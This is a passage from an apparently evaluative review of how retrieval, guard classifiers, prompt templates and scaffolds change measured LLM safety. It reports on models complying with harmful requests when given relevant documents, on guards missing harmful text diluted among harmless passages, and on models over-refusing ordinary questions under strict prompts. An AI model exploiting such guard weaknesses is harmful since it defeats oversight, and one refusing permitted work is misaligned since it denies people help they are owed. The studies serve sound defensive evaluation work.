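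This result is milder than that of An and colleagues, who found that safe documents made most of their models much less safe. The newer study used more recent models, which may explain some of the difference. The questions also differ. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a speech misleading the public about climate change, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked only for information. A model can write such a speech from almost any material on the subject, but if the template restricts it to documents that lack the requested information, the natural reply is that they do not contain it.

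A larger test on web pages also found that models became less safe when the documents were relevant to the request, but not when they were unrelated. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real pages and had GPT-4o score the responses of eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.47 with the text of a relevant page in the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched that page itself with a tool. When the model fetched an unrelated page, the average was 1.72.

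Nawal and colleagues also sorted the on-topic pages by their attitude to the harmful request. Even pages that argued against the request or warned of its dangers raised the average to 2.25, with increases for seven of the eight models. Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when given no page, but wrote one when given evacuation instructions for fire wardens. Pages with different attitudes also differ in length and source, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of attitude as cleanly as that of relevance. Still, the help desk should not assume that a manual page forbidding staff to read each other's email will make its model more cautious about the question about the manager's mailbox.

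Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They gave models access to Wikipedia or web search and concluded that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the models retrieve. In their tests on Llama-3.2-3B, a single document caused most of the fall in refusals, and neither more documents nor a more accurate search changed much. But these tests varied the number of documents and the accuracy of the search, and did not include deliberately irrelevant documents. The two studies that did include them found harm at or below its original level. Relevance therefore probably matters, even if the number of documents matters less. (An and colleagues also found a large effect from one document, though in their tests further documents made the models more unsafe.)

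Researchers have only tentative explanations. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources differs too much from the situations in safety training, so the model starts to answer and then fills the gaps from its own knowledge. Nawal and colleagues think that text on a harmful subject activates what the model already knows about it, and found that masking the subject's keywords in a page made the model refuse again.

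### Weak components that look safe

Since irrelevant documents gave the safest behaviour, a retriever that often returns irrelevant documents can make the whole system look safe. The model then gives some of its safe responses only because it lacks the information to answer. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Phi-4 refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about a method of causing fatal car accidents when it had no documents. When it had random documents, it replied that the documents were about gardening and did not mention the subject. Both responses are safe, but the second gives little evidence of what Phi-4 would do with relevant documents.

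Suppose a model responds unsafely to 40% of harmful queries when a relevant document is in its input and to 5% otherwise. BehnamGhader and colleagues' weakest retriever had a top-five share of 34%, and their strongest 82%. If these shares held for the company's corpus, then

U with the weak retriever = 34% × 40% + 66% × 5% = 16.9%
U with the strong retriever = 82% × 40% + 18% × 5% = 33.7%

Replacing the retriever would double the rate of unsafe responses, even with the same model and corpus. The company's usual tests would show an improvement, because the new retriever also finds more of the documents that employees need.

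Yu and colleagues' results are evidence against the worry that a better retriever makes the model less safe. They improved their search so that it found 49.7% of the relevant documents instead of 16.8%, and safety got slightly better if anything. However, they measured the improvement in search on a fact-checking dataset, not on the harmful questions. Their corpus was also Wikipedia, where An and colleagues found harmful answers for only about one question in twenty. A better retriever is a greater risk when the collection contains many harmful answers that the old retriever missed.

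A base model can also look safe because it is bad at using documents. An and colleagues tested eleven models, and Gemma-7B was one of the two that retrieval did not make less safe. To see why, they gave every model 445 harmless questions along with documents that contained the answers. Gemma-7B answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents were irrelevant. The other models answered between 64% and 78% correctly, and none refused more than 4.7%. An and colleagues therefore consider Gemma-7B's apparent safety misleading. A company that replaced it with a more capable model might end up with a less safe pipeline.

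This explanation doesn't fit the five models in RAG-Safety-Bench, which all answered more than 80% of harmless questions correctly when the documents contained the answer. The models that did better on harmless questions tended to answer fewer harmful ones correctly (a correlation of −0.70). With only five models, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that capable models must be less safe.

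Tests on harmless questions can also miss safety problems that appear with harmful ones. Companies often want to know whether a model keeps to its documents. When An and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B random documents with harmless questions, it answered only 0.3% correctly, so it hardly used its own knowledge. But most of its guide to evading the police came from that knowledge. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B's responses to 250 harmless prompts with and without web search.

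Retrieval can also raise the false refusal rate. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text in the retrieved documents can make a model refuse a harmless query, and that the effect depends on the model. At the help desk, a manual page describing phishing attacks might make the model refuse to answer the employee with the new phone. F therefore needs a separate test with retrieved documents.

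### Does the safest model stay the safest?

An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieved documents will probably also be the safest with them. If so, a company could choose a model from published scores even though retrieval changes the scores. Across their eleven models, the rank correlation between the two conditions is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. Mistral-V0.2, Mistral-V0.3 and Zephyr were the three least safe in both conditions. The main exception is Gemma-7B, which moved from sixth safest to second.

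The agreement is much weaker among the models that a careful company would consider. The four models that were safest without documents had unsafe response rates of 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.3% and 0.5%, but with documents their rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B. Choosing among these four by their scores without documents would have been almost random.

Yu and colleagues' figures for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 show the same pattern. Without retrieval, all four models refused 99% to 100% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, so the scores could not distinguish them. With documents retrieved from Wikipedia, refusals ranged from 68% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. The models presumably differed before retrieval was added, but the prompts alone were too easy to reveal it.

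In the other studies, the models mostly kept their safety ranking when documents were added, with some large exceptions. Zhan and colleagues tested four models with BM25 retrieval from Wikipedia on 313 plainly harmful requests. Documents raised the models' harmful response rates from 31.3%, 14.3%, 8.8% and 1.9% to 70.4%, 51.0%, 17.3% and 11.4%, respectively. The ranking stayed the same on these requests and on a second set of 919. But when the models ran as search agents, the two safest swapped places on both sets. In RAG-Safety-Bench, as the first section described, the two safest models kept their places while Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third to last.

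In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-mini was the safest of the eight models both without a page and with an on-topic page in the prompt. Adding the page moved Gemma-3-12B from last place to third and Qwen-2.5-14B from second to fourth. Some of this reordering means little, because five models scored between 1.92 and 2.02 without a page, a range within the margin of error. Yu and colleagues found a clearer reversal on SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents. Qwen-2.5-3B had the highest of five safety scores without retrieval, 4.82 out of 5, but scored 3.78 and came fourth when it retrieved from Wikipedia.

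Qwen-2.5 models fell in the rankings in three of these studies, but they also appear in more of the tests than most other families, so they had more chances to fall. Their safety training could still plausibly depend more on the form of the prompt than other families' does. If so, a company could learn something about a new model from how other models in its family behave with documents, though it would still need to test the new model itself.

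Published scores are therefore useful for ruling out clearly unsafe models. To choose among the rest, the company has to test them with documents like its own.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these measurements come from small open models. In Yu and colleagues' test of Gemma 3, larger models lost less of their safety, but even the 27-billion-parameter model refused fewer of SafeArena's harmful tasks with documents retrieved from Wikipedia (70%) than without them (91%).

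Nawal and colleagues also tested six commercial models with pages that warned against the harmful request. All six became less safe, but usually by very little. On the five-point scale, the average score rose by 0.07 for Claude Sonnet and o4-mini, 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3. Claude Sonnet had started at 1.00, the lowest possible score, so it still refused almost everything. The score rose more for Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.39) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.61, above the open models' average rise of 0.45). Commercial models can thus differ from one another about as much as small open ones. All six are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

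*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) provides related evidence on somewhat newer models. In this study the user, not a retriever, supplied the harmful text as material for a harmless task. For each text, the researchers counted how many of nine such tasks led to a harmful response. The average was 3.2 for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 1.9 for the much older GPT-4 Turbo and 0.2 for Llama 3. These averages cannot be converted into an unsafe response rate for a RAG pipeline, where the query itself may be harmful and the documents usually are not. But they count against assuming that a newer model will handle harmful material in its input more safely than the model it replaces.

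## How guard classifiers behave inside the pipeline

Most guard classifiers are language models, so retrieved documents might change their judgments as they change a base model's answers. This can only happen if the guard receives the documents, which the pipeline's engineers decide.

### What the guard reads

Engineers could move the help desk's input guard from before the retriever to after the template, so that it checks the retrieved documents as well as the query.

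A guard that reads only the query works on the kind of text that benchmarks contain, so its component score may well hold in the pipeline. But it can't detect problems that come from the retrieved documents. For example, an employee might ask for the finance team's handover notes, and the retriever might return a page that contains a password. The query is harmless, so only a guard that reads the page or the response can catch the problem. A guard that reads the documents could catch it before the model responds, but the query may then make up only a few per cent of the text it judges, while its published score probably comes from much shorter inputs.

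An output guard can read the response alone, the response with the query, or the response with everything the model received. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, built a pipeline whose output check read only the response. The input check gave the question "Where can I find people to shoot?" a harmfulness score of 0.78, but the output check gave the response 0.01 and let it through. A list of busy places looks harmless unless the reader knows it answers that question. The low score may still have been correct, because the small model in this pipeline sometimes answered harmful questions safely (six of 40 such answers were safe in a hand check). But a check that never receives the question cannot distinguish a safe answer from one that is harmful only as a reply to that question.

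In commercial products, the guard's input can depend on how a developer calls it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers guards in its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, a guard normally processes the complete prompt unless the developer tags the parts it should check. AWS suggests that RAG applications may need to tag only the user's query, since search results come from trusted sources. With Bedrock's built-in document search, the guard checks the input and the response but not the retrieved references, according to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*. Switching between these methods can therefore change which text is checked, even if the guard stays the same. Text from trusted sources can also make a model less safe, as harmless Wikipedia paragraphs did for most of An and colleagues' models.

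### Five guards with and without documents

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how guards behave when they do receive the documents. The study tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were prompted to act as guards. The 6,795 queries came from seven benchmarks and were all harmful. For each query, BM25 retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia. Each model, as an input guard, judged every query twice, once alone and once in a RAG prompt with the passages.

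The researchers tested the same five as output guards on 54,179 responses that eight models gave to the RAG prompts. Each guard judged every response once with the query alone and once with the query and its documents. The response was identical both times, so a change of judgment could only come from the documents in the guard's own input.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two judgments differ:

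flip rate = (cases where the label with documents ≠ the label without them) / (all cases)

A flip is negative if adding the documents changes the guard's answer from right to wrong, and positive if it does the reverse. The flip rate is easy to compute because it requires no correct labels, but it counts corrections and new errors alike. A guard that ignored the documents would have a perfect flip rate of 0%, but it would never catch the pasted password.

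On average, the documents flipped 10.9% of input judgments, and 72% of those flips were negative. The flip rate ranged from 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. For output judgments, the average was 8.4%. The responses had no ground-truth labels, so the researchers labelled 150 flipped cases by hand, 30 per guard, and found that 64% were negative.

She and colleagues report that documents worsened the input guards' miss rate by 7.3%, without specifying whether this is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. Their other figures settle the question. For Llama Guard 4, 90% of the flips were negative, so its miss rate rose by

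24% × 90% − 24% × 10% = 19.2 percentage points

The reported 7.3% increase in missed harmful queries must be in percentage points. Llama Guard 4's increase of about 19.2 points alone raises the average over five guards by 3.8 points, and the other four guards also had more negative flips than positive ones. A relative increase of 7.3% could be that large only if the guards had already missed more than half of the harmful queries without documents, which is implausible. Out of every 1,000 harmful queries, the average guard therefore admits 73 more when it reads the documents, and Llama Guard 4 admits about 192 more. Not all of these lead to unsafe responses, because the base model may still refuse.

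The researchers also tested 1,569 harmless queries from two benchmarks designed to provoke false refusals. Documents changed about 14% of the input judgments, but only a third of these changes turned a correct judgment into a wrong one. The documents pushed the guards towards "safe" for both harmful and harmless queries, which produced more misses and fewer false alarms. This resembles a higher threshold for flagging, so a company might offset part of the effect by lowering the threshold. At a help desk, the drop in false alarms probably helps little, because a question about a new phone rarely triggers a guard anyway.

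Output judgments flipped in both directions. The researchers labelled 200 output flips, including 50 for harmless queries, and 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". Only 36.5% of the 200 were corrections, so some of the negative flips must have been new false alarms. The 64% therefore can't be used to calculate how many extra harmful responses were delivered.

### Why harmless text hides harmful text

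A single document caused most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B's flip rate as an output guard rose from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight, and the other guards' rates rose by at most 1.5 points. But the flip rate doesn't show the direction of the flips, which changed greatly for Llama Guard 4's input judgments. With one document, 55.1% of its flips were negative, so new misses and corrections almost cancelled out. With ten documents, 94.7% were negative. Five documents flipped 24% of its judgments and raised its miss rate by 19 points. If one document had flipped as many, the miss rate would have risen by only about 2.4 points.

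Random passages also caused flips. Compared with relevant passages, they lowered the output flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the guards but raised Llama Guard 4's input flip rate. A retriever that returns irrelevant documents can therefore make the base model look safe, as the previous section described, and still change the verdicts of a guard that receives them. When She et al. replaced BM25 with Contriever, which matches texts by meaning rather than shared words, most flip rates fell, but many flips remained.

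Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) offer a likely explanation in *LongGuard*. They placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia text to make inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words, and tested 15 guards (counting strict and loose settings separately). Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful texts the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The share of harmless texts they passed fell by only 1.3 points.

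To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues also padded inputs to the same lengths with copies of the harmful text. The average share caught fell from 85% to 68% with these copies and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Most of the loss therefore comes from the harmful text making up a small share of the input. Measurements inside six of the guards support this conclusion. As the filler grew, the models gave less attention to the harmful words, and their tendency toward the label "unsafe" weakened.

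The table gives the percentage of harmful texts that five of the guards caught, by length of input.

| Guard | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

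A company comparing WildGuard with GPT-oss-safeguard on short texts would slightly prefer WildGuard, but at 4,000 words it catches 14% of harmful texts and GPT-oss-safeguard 81%. (Some of WildGuard's failures on long inputs are outputs in the wrong format, which count as errors.)

The prompts used by She and colleagues contained five passages of at least 1,000 characters, so they were probably closest in length to the 1,000-word column. Llama Guard 4 did badly in both studies. The results for Llama Guard 3 are harder to reconcile. It lost 28 points between 250 and 1,000 words in Chen and colleagues' test, but was the most stable Llama Guard model in She and colleagues' input test. This may be because She and colleagues' template put the query last, after the word "Question", while Chen and colleagues put the harmful text at various positions without a label.

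She et al. tried two remedies, and neither helped much. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned for longer, its flip rate fell by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips for three of the five input guards and all five output guards. However, for four of the input guards, it increased the share of flips that were negative.

Chen and colleagues had more success by splitting the text into pieces of at most 512 words, sized according to the length of the input, and flagging the whole text if the guard flagged any piece. At 32,000 words, this raised six guards' average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, from 40 to 79. Splitting the text takes more computation, and a guard that reads pieces separately may miss harm that arises only from their combination. For an input guard in a RAG pipeline, it is simpler to check the query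 alone and each document separately, although this can miss the same kind of harm.

### One guard in two positions

The guards that She and colleagues tested ranked differently for stability on inputs and outputs. Among the Llama Guards, version 3 was the most stable on inputs and version 4 the least, and those two swapped places on outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of all five guards on inputs and the least stable on outputs. A company that used one robustness score to choose a guard for both positions would probably make a poor choice for one of them.

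Input and output guards perform different tasks. An input guard judges the user's message, which includes the documents, so the request is a smaller part of the text it judges. An output guard judges the model's reply, which stays the same when documents are added to the user's message before it. A guard that is good at finding a harmful request among unrelated paragraphs is not necessarily good at judging replies.

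An output guard's flip rate also depended on which model had written the responses, so even a separate score for each position would be incomplete. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 had their lowest flip rates on responses from Gemma-7B, while GPT-oss-20B had its highest. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The researchers labelled 30 output flips for each guard on harmful queries, and 24 were negative for Llama Guard 4, compared with 10 for Llama Guard 3. The samples are small, but they suggest that documents may have improved the judgments of Llama Guard 3, the least stable Llama Guard.

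### What a guard adds to a particular model

A guard can only remove unsafe responses that the model would otherwise give. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests guards and models on 1,100 harmful medical queries. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 98.6% of them. In front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the unsafe response rate from 1.6% to 0.1%, or by 15 responses per 1,000 queries. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version of that model with further medical training, responded unsafely to 61.2% of the queries. If the same guard blocked every query it flagged, only the 1.4% it missed could still get unsafe responses, so it would remove at least 598 per 1,000. The same guard, with the same score, would therefore prevent about 40 times as many unsafe responses in front of UltraMedical as it did in front of Instruct.

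The harm from the guard's false refusals hardly depends on the model. The guard also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. In Hu's cost formula, with 5% of queries harmful and an unsafe response counting ten times as much as a false refusal, those blocks raise the total by at most 0.070. The guard's blocking of unsafe responses lowers the total by 0.0075 with the first model and by at least 0.299 with the second, so the guard is worth adding only to the second. The formula still overstates the guard's benefit to the first model, because it ignores the quality of safe responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for safe, helpful responses to the harmful queries fell from 96.2 to 1.3 when the guard's blocks replaced its own answers.

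### The same guard stack around different models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) tests whether the same guards can help one model and fail to help another. It simulates a nuclear power plant's control room in text, with copies of one language model playing up to five roles, such as the senior reactor operator and the safety adviser. An attacker sends messages in sessions of up to ten turns. A session counts as a failure if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, such as the removal of heat from the core. The simulator determines this, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

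The guard stack has ten layers, many of them rules about actions rather than classifiers of text. For example, one requires two people to approve important actions, and another requires the operators to cite a procedure. The researchers tested the pipeline with the whole stack on and off, in normal operation and during a small coolant leak, and with and without the safety adviser. They ran about 72 sessions per model in each of these eight configurations. The table gives the percentage of sessions that ended in failure.

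| Plant | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, guards off | GPT-5.4 mini, guards on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guards off | Claude Haiku 4.5, guards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | yes | 18.1 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 43.1 |
| Normal | no | 26.4 | 20.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Leak | yes | 40.3 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Leak | no | 23.6 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 44.4 |
| All | | 27.1 | 20.2 | 36.4 | 38.5 |

Overall, the stack lowered the failure rate by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether the stack raises or lowers the failure rate depends only on the operator model, but in their figures it also depends on the configuration. Without the adviser, the stack raised GPT's failure rate during a leak and lowered Claude's in normal operation.

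The evidence that the guards harmed Claude is weak, because a 2.1-point difference between two groups of fewer than 300 sessions could easily be chance. The evidence that the effect differs between the models is stronger. In normal operation with the adviser, the stack lowered GPT's rate by 16.7 points and raised Claude's by 9.8, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. But Lee and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed and warn that the largest effects need repeating. The attacker also generated new messages for each model, so differences in the attacks may explain some of the gap.

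One proposed explanation is that the guard layers respond only when operators express their actions in a recognisable structure, and Claude more often wrote free prose. This could explain why a stack of guards has no effect, but not why it would raise the failure rate. The adviser may explain more, because it runs on the same model as the operators, so replacing that model also replaces this safeguard. In the logs, the Claude-based adviser approved many requests from people falsely claiming authority, while the GPT-based adviser vetoed the same requests. With the guards on in normal operation, adding the adviser cut GPT's failure rate from 20.8% to 1.4% and raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%.

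Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, which failed in 8.7% to 12.1% of them. At least one model failed in 50 sessions, and no session caused all four to fail. This is roughly what chance would produce, though they call the failures nearly disjoint. If the models failed independently at these rates, at least one would fail in about 55 sessions, and almost certainly no session would cause all four to fail. Two models with the same failure rate can still give a guard quite different failures to catch.

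### Scores that name the model

When Meta released Llama Guard 3 in 2024, it reported a more informative score, which measured how much the guard changed the violations and false refusals of one model, Llama 3 405B. On English prompts, filtering the model's inputs removed 76% of violations and increased false refusals by 95%. Filtering its outputs removed 75% of violations and increased false refusals by only 25%.

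The output figure means the guard missed about 25% of this model's violations. When Meta tested the guard separately as a classifier of English responses, it missed only 6.9% of the violating ones. Multiplying the model's violation rate by that 6.9% would have predicted less than a third of the violations that got through. Differences in the test material may explain part of this gap.

Meta's percentages are specific to Llama 3 405B. If that model refused 2% of harmless requests on its own, a 95% increase would add 1.9 percentage points. In front of a model that already refused 10%, the same input guard would block the same harmless requests and might again add about 1.9 points, but that would be an increase of only 19%. Even with Llama 3 405B alone, output filtering removed 75% of violations in English but only 34% in Italian and 39% in Thai.

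## How prompt templates and scaffolds change measured safety

Like guard classifiers, prompt templates need to be tested with each model they will be used with, because an instruction that makes one model safer may do nothing for another. The same applies to scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times, or in several roles, to complete one task.

### Main effects and interaction effects

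Suppose the help desk can choose between two base models and two templates, and measures the unsafe response rate of each of the four combinations. The figures are invented.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 12% | +8 |
| Model B | 12% | 4% | −8 |
| Average | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The main effect of the template is its average effect over the models, which is zero here. The main effect of the model is also zero, since each model averages 8% over the two templates. Judging by the averages, neither choice matters, yet the worst combinations produce three times as many unsafe responses as the best. The interaction effect is the difference between the two models' changes:

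(12 − 4) − (4 − 12) = 16 percentage points

If the interaction were zero, the company could test three combinations and predict the fourth. But here, Template 2 adds 8 points with Model A, so the company would predict 20% for Model B with Template 2, when the actual rate is 4%.

Most interactions are milder than this. A template may help one model more than the other, but the safer model may still stay safer. Some interactions arise just because a model that already responds unsafely to only 1% of queries has little room to improve.

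### Safety instructions in the template

An and colleagues changed the template's instruction and the documents at the same time, so they could not separate the two effects. Some newer studies change only the system prompt, the part of the template that holds the developer's standing instructions.

The largest of these is *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), which tested 13 models with each of 72 system prompts. The prompts were written in eight families, such as "answer first" and "refuse first". The ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, but the three frontier models received only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost.

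A model can refuse more unsafe requests because it distinguishes them better from safe ones, or because it refuses more of everything. To tell these apart, Gupta and Tanwisuth used two measures from signal detection theory. H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
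c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.553 with the "answer" prompts and 0.302 with the "refuse" prompts, and it shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. Average d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 across the prompt families that differed most, while d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open models. This is favorable for component scores, because how well a model separates safe from unsafe requests depends much more on the model than on the system prompt.

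But the unsafe response rate, U, and the false refusal rate, F, also depend on c. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average, moving c from its "answer" value to its "refuse" value raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. A company that measured only U would miss the increase in false refusals. Suppose 1% of the help desk's queries are harmful and the model gives an unsafe response to every harmful query it doesn't refuse. By Hu's cost formula, the stricter prompt is then worthwhile only if one unsafe response is at least as bad as about 36 false refusals.

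All 13 models moved in the same direction, but *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the size of the change is very hard to predict. In that study, five models received 36 research questions about protein design, five times each, under four system prompts. A third of the questions were about ordinary human proteins, and the rest were about proteins with some biosecurity risk. The table gives the percentage refused under three of the prompts.

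| Model | No system prompt | User is a credentialed researcher | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

On average, the instruction to refuse when in doubt raised the refusal rate by 29 points compared with no system prompt. A company using that average to predict Nova Pro's refusal rate would be wrong by 58 points. Nova Pro moved from joint last to second, ahead of Claude Sonnet, by refusing almost indiscriminately. To reach its refusal rate of 86.7%, it must have refused at least 60% of the ordinary questions, even if it refused every risky one.

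The two Claude models may look stable for a different reason. Most of their refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's service rather than the models' own text, and Weidener and colleagues think this filter acts before the system prompt has any influence. If so, the test counted as a model what was already a small pipeline with its own filter. Opus also had little room to rise.

Safety instructions can affect an agent's work with tools too. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, gave six models 580 office tasks, such as listing a customer's recent orders. In about a third of the tasks, the tool results had errors, missing data or misleading instructions. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points but Gemini-3-Pro's by only 0.3 and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4, and it lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3. Changes of less than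 half a point could easily be chance. DeepSeek chose the wrong tool more often than the stronger models did, and explicit guidance may have helped with that. The score counts a task as correct if both the answer and the tool calls are right, so it measures reliability more than harm. Checking each tool call before it ran raised all six models' scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

### Three scaffolds around six models

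*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the most thorough study of scaffolds, and its October revision covers 60,112 scored evaluations. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards, though the final analysis departs from the plan in several documented ways.

The six models were Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each answered questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The third, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinions. "Safe" therefore means something different on each benchmark, and on TruthfulQA it means correct.

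The models answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls (the workers) answer the parts, and a final call (the reducer) combines their answers.

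Direct calls gave safe answers 75.9% of the time, ReAct 75.1%, the multi-agent scaffold 75.0% and map-reduce 68.6%. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 points, and both passed a test for staying within 2 points of direct calls, a margin Gringras had set in advance. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered the rate by 5.6 points when Opus's results were excluded.

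Most of the loss from map-reduce came from the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA and BBQ. In an invented BBQ-style question, a grandfather and grandson are standing outside a phone shop, one of them cannot use an app, and the model must say which. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "cannot be determined", which is correct. If the model splits this into smaller questions, a worker may have to say which age group has more trouble with apps. It answers "older people", and the reducer chooses the grandfather.

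Gringras recorded the input to each call in the map-reduce scaffold. Half of 150 inputs to the splitting step contained answer options, but at most 4% of the inputs at any worker position did. The reducer still received the full question with its options. Gringras then repeated 200 questions with the options added to every worker's prompt. Opus answered 189 of them safely with direct calls, 157 with the original map-reduce prompts, and 186 with the options added. Adding the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the safety lost under map-reduce for four of the five models tested, but none of it for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so part of the recovery may come from that instruction.

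The help desk's questions have no answer options, but splitting them could remove something more important, the words that reveal an employee's purpose. If an employee asks "How can I read my manager's email without her noticing?", a worker might receive only "How does a user open another mailbox?" Gringras did not test this example, but Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe prompts when it received them directly and 83.2% through map-reduce.

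The multi-agent scaffold lowered the average safe rate only slightly, but its effect varied by benchmark. Its critic raised the safe rate by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA but lowered it by about 7.6 points on BBQ. On BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

Gringras also tested how much the wording of a review prompt matters, keeping the number of calls the same and changing only how forcefully the prompt instructed the model to look for bias or misconceptions. Compared with direct answers, the most forceful wording lowered BBQ accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy by 0.4 points for Opus and 18.7 for Llama 4. With the strong warnings about bias, the models more often answered that they could not tell, even when the passage gave the answer. The mildest wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points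 for every model, so the extra calls alone do not explain the losses.

### Do the scores carry over?

These results give some support for reusing scores from direct calls. Two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average. Gringras also calculated that the benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variation across all safe and unsafe outcomes, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for only 0.5%.

These variance shares are easy to misread, because the entire 7.3-point loss from map-reduce is part of that 0.5%. The four safe rates vary around their mean of 73.7% with a variance of about 0.0009. The variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with that mean is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.19. Dividing the first by the second gives about half a per cent. Most of the variation lies between individual questions, so even an important factor has a small share. Choosing the model accounts for only 1.5%, and nobody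 would conclude that the choice of model is unimportant: among the five models with results on all four benchmarks, the safe rate with direct calls ranged from 67.0% for Llama 4 to 85.2% for Opus. The benchmark's large share partly reflects how differently the four benchmarks define and score safety. (Variance shares are more useful for deciding where to spend a testing budget.)

The average also hides changes in opposite directions. The table gives the percentage of sycophancy benchmark answers in which the model resisted agreeing with the user. Gemini is missing because its provider had served a different version of the model.

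| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

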